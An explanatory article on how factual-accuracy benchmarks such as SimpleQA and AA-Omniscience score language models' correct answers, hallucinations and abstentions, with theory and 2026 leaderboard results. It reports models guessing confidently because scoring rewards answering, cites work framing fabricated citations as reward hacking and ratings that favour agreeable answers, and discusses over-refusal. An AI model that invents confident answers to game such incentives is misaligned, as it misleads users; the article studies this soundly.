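# Accuracy, hallucination and abstention in frontier language models

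## What the tests ask and how answers are counted

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of text to produce text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, among many other things. When a model lacks the right answer, it can hallucinate, giving a wrong answer that usually reads just as fluently, or abstain, replying with something like "I don't know". Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, differ widely in how often they do each. Companies, academic groups and independent testers measure the difference with large sets of short factual questions. Even the best models miss many of them. In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of specialist knowledge from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis.

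### Closed-book questions

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) illustrates its test with the question of which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. The question is closed-book, meaning the model must answer from what it learned in training, without a search engine, documents or tools.

The short format keeps grading manageable. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that a long reply can contain dozens of factual claims. Someone would have to check each of them, whereas a question with one short answer needs only one comparison.

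Testing without search has a different purpose, which is to measure what the model learned in training. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with tools score almost perfectly on its questions, so a run with search would reveal very little about stored knowledge. Stored knowledge still matters for a model that can search. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model needs to understand context and acronyms before it can search for them efficiently.

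A fair comparison needs questions whose answers stay the same over time and that the model has had a chance to learn. For the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Google's researchers kept only questions with answers that Wikipedia supports, since models have very likely trained on Wikipedia. They also required that the fact be fixed or that the question tie it to a date, such as who was US president in 1995.

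### SimpleQA, the model for later tests

Most of the conventions come from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI released in October 2024 (Wei et al.). OpenAI hired people to write the questions while browsing the web. Each question had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change and that a web page supported. A writer could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct; the question had to ask for a city or a company. Writers also had to choose questions that OpenAI's own models got wrong, which can affect comparisons between different developers' models. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed.

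Some of the reference answers that make up the answer key are still wrong. To estimate how many, OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and 56 of that person's answers didn't match the key. Wei and colleagues traced 15 of the mismatches to the automatic grader, seven to incomplete answers and six to misread sources. The other 28 came from real faults in the data, such as ambiguous questions or reputable websites that contradict each other. Wei and colleagues therefore estimated that about 3% of the test is faulty. That matters little for a model that answers 60% of the questions wrongly, but for one that is wrong on 6%, these faults could account for up to half of its apparent errors.

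OpenAI gave a version of ChatGPT the question, the reference answer and the response, and instructed it to assign one of three grades. A response is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and contradicts no part of it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if it hedges. It is "not attempted" if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it. For example, when the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst", the response "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. A response that names Weghorst but adds, without much certainty, that van Dijk scored too is also incorrect. A response that advises the user to browse the internet counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues did not formally study the grader's accuracy, but they read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades.

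Other groups adopted SimpleQA's format. Within about a month of SimpleQA's release, *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) had used the format to test more than 40 models on questions in Chinese. The grading instructions for AA-Omniscience reuse several of SimpleQA's worked examples.

SimpleQA, though, is now outdated as a measure of frontier models. The best model in OpenAI's original comparison, o1-preview, got 42.7% of the questions right, and every model in that comparison has long been superseded. Haas and colleagues at Google also found wrong labels, an uneven spread of topics and a lot of repetition in the question set, including 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, and they cut the set to 1,000 questions.

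At one stage of that work they dropped 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions, about 12%, because the wording was ambiguous or the sources could not be reconciled. That is well above OpenAI's 3%, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. The earlier filtering had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, and good models tend to be marked wrong when the answer key is faulty. Faulty answer keys are probably more common among the hardest questions of any such test.

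### Four possible outcomes

AA-Omniscience adds a fourth grade to SimpleQA's three. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The answer key lists 24.8.

- Correct: "24.8".
- Partly correct: "25", which is accurate but not at the level of detail the question asks for.
- Wrong: "28.0".
- Not attempted: a reply that the model isn't certain of the value without checking a reliable source.

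The boundaries between these categories are less clear than they look. The AA-Omniscience grading instructions accept "100.2 million" as correct where the answer key has 100 million, but class "28.1 million" as only partly correct where the key has 28. Numeric answers were also a problem in SimpleQA, and Haas and colleagues rewrote its numeric keys as ranges, so that 8,333 now counts as correct for a quantity whose exact value is 8,282. On the same 1,073 questions, that change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4.

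Hedged answers matter because they fall between a wrong answer and an abstention. If a model offers three candidates and commits to none, SimpleQA's original instructions count the reply as incorrect, while the revised instructions from Haas and colleagues count it as not attempted. The revised instructions grade a hedged reply on its content only if it settles on one candidate. The same reply can therefore count as a hallucination on one test and an abstention on another.

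A model's abstention rate also depends on the instructions it is given. Artificial Analysis tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. By contrast, since August 2026 the research group Epoch AI has told models taking *SimpleQA Verified* that there is no penalty for being wrong and that they should give their best guess. Abstentions have almost disappeared from Epoch AI's results, so its scores on this test now measure only knowledge.

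### The measures

C is the number of correct answers, P the number of partly correct answers, W the number of wrong answers and N the number of questions not attempted. The total, T, is C + P + W + N. If a hypothetical model faces 100 questions, gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and declines the other 30, then C = 40, P = 0, W = 30, N = 30 and T = 100.

| Measure | Formula | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
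| Attempt rate | (C + P + W) / T | 70% |
| Accuracy | C / T | 40% |
| Accuracy when answering | C / (C + P + W) | 57% |
| Wrong-answer share | W / T | 30% |
| Hallucination rate | W / (P + W + N) | 50% |
| Penalty-weighted score, penalty k | 100 × (C − k × W) / T | 10 if k = 1 |

Accuracy treats an abstention like a wrong answer, since neither adds to the number of correct answers. Guessing instead of abstaining can therefore raise a model's accuracy but never lower it. Accuracy when answering excludes abstentions, so a model that answered one easy question correctly and declined the other 99 would score 100%.

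Wei and colleagues combined the two into an F-score, their harmonic mean, which for a test without partly correct answers is 2C / (2C + 2W + N). They also reported a flaw in this measure, which they credit to the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai. A guess with a better than even chance of being right always raises the expected score. Less likely guesses can raise it too. Replacing an abstention with a guess adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, twice the chance of being right to the numerator, so guessing raises the expected score whenever that chance exceeds half the model's current F-score. For the invented model, which has an F-score of 47%, a 24% chance is enough.

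The penalty-weighted score closes this loophole by subtracting points for wrong answers, but somebody has to choose how many. With a penalty of half a point, the invented model scores 25. With a penalty of one it scores 10, and with a penalty of nine, which Wei and colleagues use as an illustration, it scores −230. At nine, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right, which none of the models they tested achieved. Jackson and colleagues set the penalty at one and call the result the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100, and partly correct answers count as zero, like abstentions. It was renamed the Net Score in version 1.1 of the test.

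Artificial Analysis, which publishes this score, doesn't use it in its overall ranking of models. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the ranking includes two separate components instead: accuracy, with a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate, with a weight of 5%. The choice of measure can change which model comes first.

### Three hallucination rates

The hypothetical model's 30 wrong answers give a "hallucination rate" of 30%, 43% or 50%, depending on the denominator.

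Dividing the wrong answers by all 100 questions gives the wrong-answer share, 30%. This is the chance that someone who asks the model one of these questions gets a wrong answer. OpenAI (2025) appears to use this measure in the system card, or safety report, for its o3 and o4-mini models, although the card does not state the denominator. On SimpleQA, the card lists an accuracy of 47% and a hallucination rate of 44% for the older model o1. If both are shares of all questions, o1 abstained on the remaining 9%, close to the 9.2% that Wei and colleagues recorded for o1-preview, an early release of the same model. The figures don't rule out that OpenAI divided by attempted answers instead, in which case o1 would have declined about 16% of the questions.

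Dividing the number of wrong answers by the 70 attempted gives 43%, the chance that an answer is wrong when the model offers one. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, defines the hallucination rate this way. A model could lower this rate by refusing nearly every question, so *HalluLens* also reports a "false refusal rate", the share of answerable questions that the model declines.

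Artificial Analysis divides the 30 wrong answers by the 60 questions the model did not get right, which gives 50%. This is meant to measure how often a model that lacks the answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting it doesn't know. The measure is approximate because lucky guesses count as correct and are therefore excluded. From here on, "hallucination rate" has this meaning unless another definition is stated.

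In OpenAI's original SimpleQA results, GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined 35%.

| Wrong answers divided by | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 61% | 36% |
| Attempted answers | 61% | 56% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 98% | 51% |

The two models look much alike on the middle row, but one looks twice as bad as the other on the bottom row. GPT-4o's 98% means that it almost never declined to answer when it didn't know the answer, not that nearly everything it produced was false. A model that answered every question and got 95 out of 100 right would have a hallucination rate of 100% by this definition, even though only 5% of its answers were wrong. A reader who wants to know how often a model will be wrong also needs its accuracy.

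Researchers also disagree about what "hallucination" means. Bang and colleagues define it as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text the user supplied. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date after the 2024 Paris games, but it is not a hallucination by their definition. Jackson and colleagues reject this standard and grade answers against authoritative sources. In practice, the two definitions differ less on questions about stable facts, and most closed-book tests count any answer the grader marked wrong as a hallucination.

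### What short-answer tests leave out

People often ask models for answers longer than a name or a date. To test long answers, *Long-form factuality in large language models* uses a language model to split each response into individual facts and check each one with Google searches. Wei and colleagues leave open whether models that do well on short questions also do well on long answers, and there is some reason to doubt that abstention, in particular, carries over. In the HalluLens results, Claude 3 Haiku declined 64% of short questions but only 9% of requests for a paragraph or more. The longer requests drew on better-known Wikipedia pages, so easier material may explain part of the drop.

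Closed-book tests also leave out answers based on a document, which are judged by whether they are faithful to the text. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the games were held according to the document and answers "Paris", it fails because its answer, though true, contradicts the text.

Every question in a test like SimpleQA has an answer, so a correct answer is always better than declining. One part of HalluLens instead uses questions about things that do not exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica* and a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, and counts any description a model gives of them as a hallucination.

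## Why a model may guess instead of declining: the theory

Whether guessing raises a model's average score depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Under the penalty-weighted score, where the penalty is L points (k in the table of measures), a model with probability p of being right gains p − L × (1 − p) points on average by answering and none by declining. Answering is therefore better whenever p is greater than the confidence threshold, L/(1 + L).

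| Penalty L | Confidence threshold | Average score from an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the score is plain accuracy, and any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. A random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so it adds 1/365 of a point on average. With a penalty of one point, the same guess loses almost a point on average. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the case for guessing is strongest on multiple-choice questions, where even a blind pick has a fair chance of being right. On an open question, a model with no idea of the answer may gain nothing by guessing.

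Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this incentive to explain hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that the first stage of training produces errors, and that later stages fail to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

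### Why pretraining produces errors

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Some of that text is false, and the model can learn the falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues show that errors would arise even if every statement in the text were true.

Their proof compares producing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are randomly chosen errors. Any language model can take it: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem then links the two tasks:

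error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in recognising − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones. It is small for a fact like a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their share of the real data. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

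Both kinds of mistake in the recognition test lead to false output. If a false statement is above the cut-off, the model will produce it with a probability at least twice its weight in the test. If a true statement is below the cut-off, a calibrated model must place as much probability below the cut-off as the real data does. Only a little of that probability, at most V/E, can go to true statements, and the rest goes to false ones.

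The difficulty of recognition depends on the material. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can't work out one it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts are missing by using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear over and over, and models rarely get them wrong. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because the proof already allows for them. The earlier version of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), didn't cover questions or abstentions.

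Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between rare facts and errors. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts at a time and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate (here, false statements as a share of all generated statements) rose from about 0 to about 50%. They also fine-tuned language models on short biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which deliberately worsens calibration, cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. Hallucination increased with the share of facts seen only once, as the theory predicts, but how steeply it increases depends on the model and the data. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal.

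The 20% figure assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training data, but test writers look for hard ones, so it does not predict results on a test like SimpleQA. Models also make errors about facts that are not rare. They have often invented references to books and articles, even though real ones are mentioned more than once on the web. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are poor at storing lists of such works.

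The theorem also does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucination is not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain.

### Why later training may not remove them

After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give better responses, which reduces hallucination. According to Kalai and colleagues, this training doesn't reduce it further because developers choose data, methods and finished models using scores that count "I don't know" as a failure. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. In WildBench, a language model grades replies to real user requests out of 10. Even there, the grader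 is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

Training can also create this incentive directly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives the example of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model for its better responses. When developers use GRPO with school mathematics problems, a response earns a reward only if its number matches the answer key, so declining earns zero, just as a wrong answer does.

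Accuracy reveals little about how often a model guesses. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini would rank higher with a penalty of a tenth of a point per wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether judging models by accuracy would discourage developers from adopting a fix that reduces wrong answers. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy also fell. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 49% to 42%, while its score with a penalty of one, where each wrong answer cancels a correct one, rose from 5 to 28 out of 100. A developer who looked only at accuracy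 would reject the change. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the fix improved the score at every penalty they tried, so they propose adding such rules to existing benchmarks. They concede that real users rarely specify how sure they want a model to be.

This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but it is harder to tell how much of the guessing it causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and a reward for answering as causes but do not separate the two empirically.

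### Do models have a confidence they can use?

A threshold is useful only to a model that can estimate its own chance of being right. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* Their attempts to train one 14-billion-parameter model with penalties for wrong answers brought no consistent gains.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, including questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. The researchers then used each model's stated confidence to decide which questions it should decline. At penalties of 10 or more, this improved the results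 of all ten models on that exam.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. Their figures also show that this information can be poor. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89% on the exam, and its confidence and accuracy differed by about 50 percentage points on average. Even when the researchers decided whether the models should answer, all ten scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

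GPT-5-mini was one of those ten models, yet it declined to answer most SimpleQA questions. It seems to have declined mainly those it would have gotten wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told it that wrong answers would not be penalized, it answered nearly all the questions. About 9% of the additional answers were correct, compared with 43% of those it gave without that instruction. So the model can to some extent distinguish the short factual questions it can answer from those it can't, though this ability may not extend to difficult exam problems.

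The other main objection is that benchmarks are only one incentive to answer, because developers also train models on people's ratings of responses. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) cites research in which such ratings sometimes favoured agreeable or convincingly written answers over true ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on ratings rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. Neither paper measures this effect, but if it is large, changing how benchmarks count wrong answers would remove only part of the incentive.

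### What happens inside the model

Researchers can also look for the decision in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They first measured how confident each model was in its choice, then asked again with a fifth option, to abstain. In GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, and its effect was about ten times as large as that of the alternative explanations they tested. The researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time.

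To test for cause and effect, researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence, then subtracted the average over 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. Adding this difference to the model's activations while it worked on other questions made it abstain less often, and subtracting the difference made it abstain more often.

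The experiment shows that, under favourable conditions, something resembling confidence can control whether a model answers or abstains. The researchers warned the models that some questions might have no correct option and told them it was better to be safe than sorry. They also defined high confidence by how far the best answer's probability exceeded that of abstaining, so the change may have acted partly on the inclination to abstain itself.

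Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, investigated why models so often answer even if they carry a signal of uncertainty. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The test questions included some with no definitive answer and others that came with a text lacking the necessary information. Just before a model produced its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin a reply such as "I don't know". The stronger tendency matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. The comparison separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but the tendency to answer was still stronger on more than a quarter of the unanswerable ones.

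Nguyen and colleagues then adjusted the strength of individual parts of each network to find those that mattered most for the decision. In the median model, these made up about 5% of the parts. Parts that favour answering were more common in the earlier layers, while those that favour declining tended to act later, often too weakly to reverse the outcome. Amplifying each group up to threefold moved behaviour in the expected direction, averaged over the ten models:

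| Change to the network | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Parts favouring answering amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Parts favouring declining amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Much stronger amplification of the parts that promote answering almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions. But the model still answered many unanswerable questions even after a thousandfold increase in the parts that promote declining.

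Removing the parts that favour declining made the models switch from declining to answering more often than the reverse, as expected. But removing the parts that favour answering also made the models answer more, and made them worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so these parts evidently do more than push towards an answer.

A small additional network that took the activity of the identified parts as input made the right decision 81% of the time, about 12 percentage points more often than the models' own preference. This supports the view that models contain information about when to decline that they don't fully use. But the study covers only questions that a model should decline, so it provides no direct evidence about wrong answers to answerable questions, which are what SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience count.

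### What the theory predicts about differences between models

If training sets the threshold for answering, two models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how often they answer, and most of the difference will be in their wrong answers. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini show this pattern. A model selected purely for accuracy should attempt nearly every question and have a hallucination rate close to 100%, as GPT-4o did on SimpleQA.

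A high hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model follows a bad rule. With a penalty of one, a model that has a 60% chance of being right on every question should answer them all, even though its hallucination rate would then be 100%. Declining every question would reduce both the hallucination rate and the score to zero.

The theory explains less well why models from different developers decline at such different rates. Accuracy-based benchmarks reward guessing for every company, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% of SimpleQA questions and GPT-4o only 1%. Different rewards for declining during training could explain this gap, but the theory doesn't predict which developers would choose them. It also doesn't predict whether a model that learns more facts gets better at recognising what it doesn't know. When a new model declines less often than its predecessor, it may know more,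 need less confidence to answer, or be overconfident, and the attempt rate alone can't distinguish between these.

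## An independent comparison of many models: AA-Omniscience

Comparing models from different developers requires giving them all the same questions under the same instructions. Artificial Analysis has done this since November 2025 with AA-Omniscience. The firm runs the test itself, although developers sometimes give it early access to their models. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 before its release in September.

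### How Artificial Analysis made the questions

Jackson and colleagues wanted to test knowledge that people need at work, not trivia. The first version of AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. These domains accounted for 44% of US wages in 2024. The topics are divided into 89 sub-topics, such as taxation, public policy and Python data libraries.

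Artificial Analysis automated most of the work of creating its questions, whereas people wrote those in SimpleQA. It used an agent, a program in which a language model (here OpenAI's GPT-5) carries out a series of steps. The agent starts from authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, and uses the latest versions where possible. It turns single facts from these sources into questions with a short, exact answer, such as a date, name or number. Then it filters and revises the questions, and people review the results.

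Many of the revisions remove ambiguity. The question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Other revisions make a question understandable without its source. One draft question was about the error in "the example of super.prop", which made sense only to someone looking at the source page, so the agent rewrote it to describe the JavaScript operation that causes the error. The agent discarded a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because the answer is a fact about a document, not about Python.

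The questions are meant to be so hard that only an expert in the field would know the answer. Artificial Analysis tried them on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult. A model that is 40% accurate on this test would therefore probably do much better on everyday work questions. Jackson and colleagues warn that their comparisons of models may not hold for questions of a different difficulty.

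They also preferred recent facts, which could have disadvantaged models with older training data. The effect at launch was small, since fewer than 2% of the questions depended on information first published in 2025.

### How a run works

The questions are closed-book. The instructions name the topic and ask for the answer alone. They also tell the model to say so if it doesn't know the answer or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

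The instructions don't specify how much better. With the Omniscience Index's penalty of one, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. A model that interprets the sentence as requiring near-certainty will decline far more often, and the prompt doesn't include any warning that this would lower its score. Some differences between models may therefore come from how they interpret this sentence.

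Another language model then gives each response one of the test's four grades. For the first version, Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because its grades matched human grades more closely than those of three alternatives, including GPT-5. They don't report how often it agreed with the humans.

The grading instructions are strict about identifiers. If the question is which version of the software library NumPy introduced a feature and the answer key has "1.5.0", a reply of "1.5" is wrong. The instructions are more lenient about hedging. In one example, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the correct answer is Carl Ginet. If a model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grade is "not attempted". SimpleQA's original instructions would probably have counted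 that reply as incorrect.

Artificial Analysis runs each model through the questions once. To check that a single run is enough, Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times and found that the standard deviation of the Index was below 0.005. That is half a point if they measured it before multiplying by 100, which seems likely. The choice of questions adds more uncertainty. If the 6,000 questions are a random sample of all those the firm could have asked, the Index of a leading model has a margin of error of about two points either way, so a gap of a point or two between models is weak evidence that one is better.

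### Launch results, November 2025

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models for the launch, and only three scored above zero on the Index: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The other 33 gave more wrong answers than correct ones. The table shows four of the models, with the wrong-answer shares and the last two Index values calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Index |
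|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |

Claude 4.1 Opus answered slightly fewer questions correctly than Grok 4 and GPT-5 but came first because it guessed less. For every 100 questions, GPT-5 gave about three more correct answers than Claude 4.1 Opus and about 18 more wrong ones.

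Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, had the lowest hallucination rate. The paper reports 26%, while the launch announcement by Jackson and colleagues gives both 28% and 26%. The model's Index was still negative because its factual recall was so limited that, even with few attempts, it gave more wrong answers than correct ones. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model may suit applications with a search tool, since a model that can detect gaps in its knowledge can look up the missing facts. That is plausible, but a test without tools doesn't measure whether the model would search at the right times.

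The lowest attempt rate among the 36 models was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. The paper doesn't name the model at 42%, but it must be Claude 4.5 Haiku, because a model's attempt rate can't be lower than its hallucination rate and every other model had a hallucination rate of at least 48%. Nearly all models in late 2025 attempted about two-thirds of the questions or more, even though the instructions invited them to decline and most of them got well under half of the questions right.

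Scores were so low that a model that declined every question would have placed fourth, with a score of zero. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation of the Index and consider reducing the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point. No model they tested came close to declining everything, so this didn't distort the ranking, but very different models can still score near zero.

General ability did not reliably predict these results. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, but scored poorly here because of their high hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model that ranked below the frontier models of the time on general tasks, had a hallucination rate of 51% and did better than Kimi K2 Thinking. Models that cost more to run tended to have a higher Omniscience Index, though Claude 4.5 Haiku beat GPT-5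 at high effort, which was much more expensive. No model led in all six domains.

### Version 1.1

By autumn 2026 the best models got about two-thirds of the questions right, and some questions had become too easy to distinguish between them. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1, which removed those questions and the 600 that the firm had made public, added new ones, and revised others that were ambiguous or had faulty answers. The new version has 3,000 questions, and each model still answers them once, without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Because there are half as many questions as before, the margin of error on the Index is wider, at between two and three points.

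Scores on the new version are two points lower on average, but the median difference is 0.6 points, so a minority of models must have lost much more than the rest. A lower score on version 1.1 does not mean a model has become worse.

Removing questions that a model answered correctly lowers its accuracy but doesn't affect its hallucination rate, which is calculated without correct answers. The removals therefore can't explain why the hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 15% on version 1 to 4% on version 1.1, or from about 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions to about two. Corrections to the answer key could account for part of the drop, since faulty questions matter most for a model with few real errors. But the same corrections should have helped other models too, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only moved from 51% to 50%. The new questions may have been harder, leading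 Astra to guess and Argon to decline. Argon may also have changed between the two runs, as Google was still rolling it out to selected users. Whatever the cause, hallucination rates from the two versions can't safely be compared.

### The leading models from September to November 2026

The version 1 figures for Argon and GPT-6 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.1 from the firm's September evaluation. Most of the version 1.1 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the firm's leaderboard of about November 1. The figures for the newest OpenAI model come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

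The Index equals accuracy minus the product of the hallucination rate and the share of questions the model didn't get right, so any two of the Index, accuracy and hallucination rate determine the third. Values marked ≈ were calculated this way, and a dash marks values that the firm's written summaries neither state nor give enough information to calculate.

| Model | Test version | Effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
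|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | high | 50% | 15% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | max | 63% | 51% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | max | 67% | 73% | ≈ 43 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | high | 58% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | max | ≈ 65% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | high | 48% | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | max | 68% | ≈ 69% | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.1 | max | – | 50% | – |
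| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1 | max | second highest | 59% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | max | highest | – | – |

On version 1, the three models were practically tied on the Index, but with very different mixes of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. It got about 67% of all questions right, 24% wrong and 2% partly right. Argon got 50% right and only 7% or 8% wrong, and abstained on most of the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 is clearly more useful to someone who can easily check its answers, but someone who can't may well prefer Argon. A different penalty would separate their Index scores.

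Gemini 4 Carbon did better on version 1.1 because it knew more than Argon and was almost as cautious. Per 100 questions, it got ten more right and two or three more wrong. Its six-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is too large to be plausibly explained by chance in the choice of questions, but chance could plausibly explain the two-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and the models that scored 46.

Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 also differ in how often the answers they give are correct. Excluding partly correct answers, about 93% of Carbon's answers were correct, compared with 79% of Claude Opus 5.5's. But Claude Opus 5.5 gave correct answers to about seven more of every 100 questions asked.

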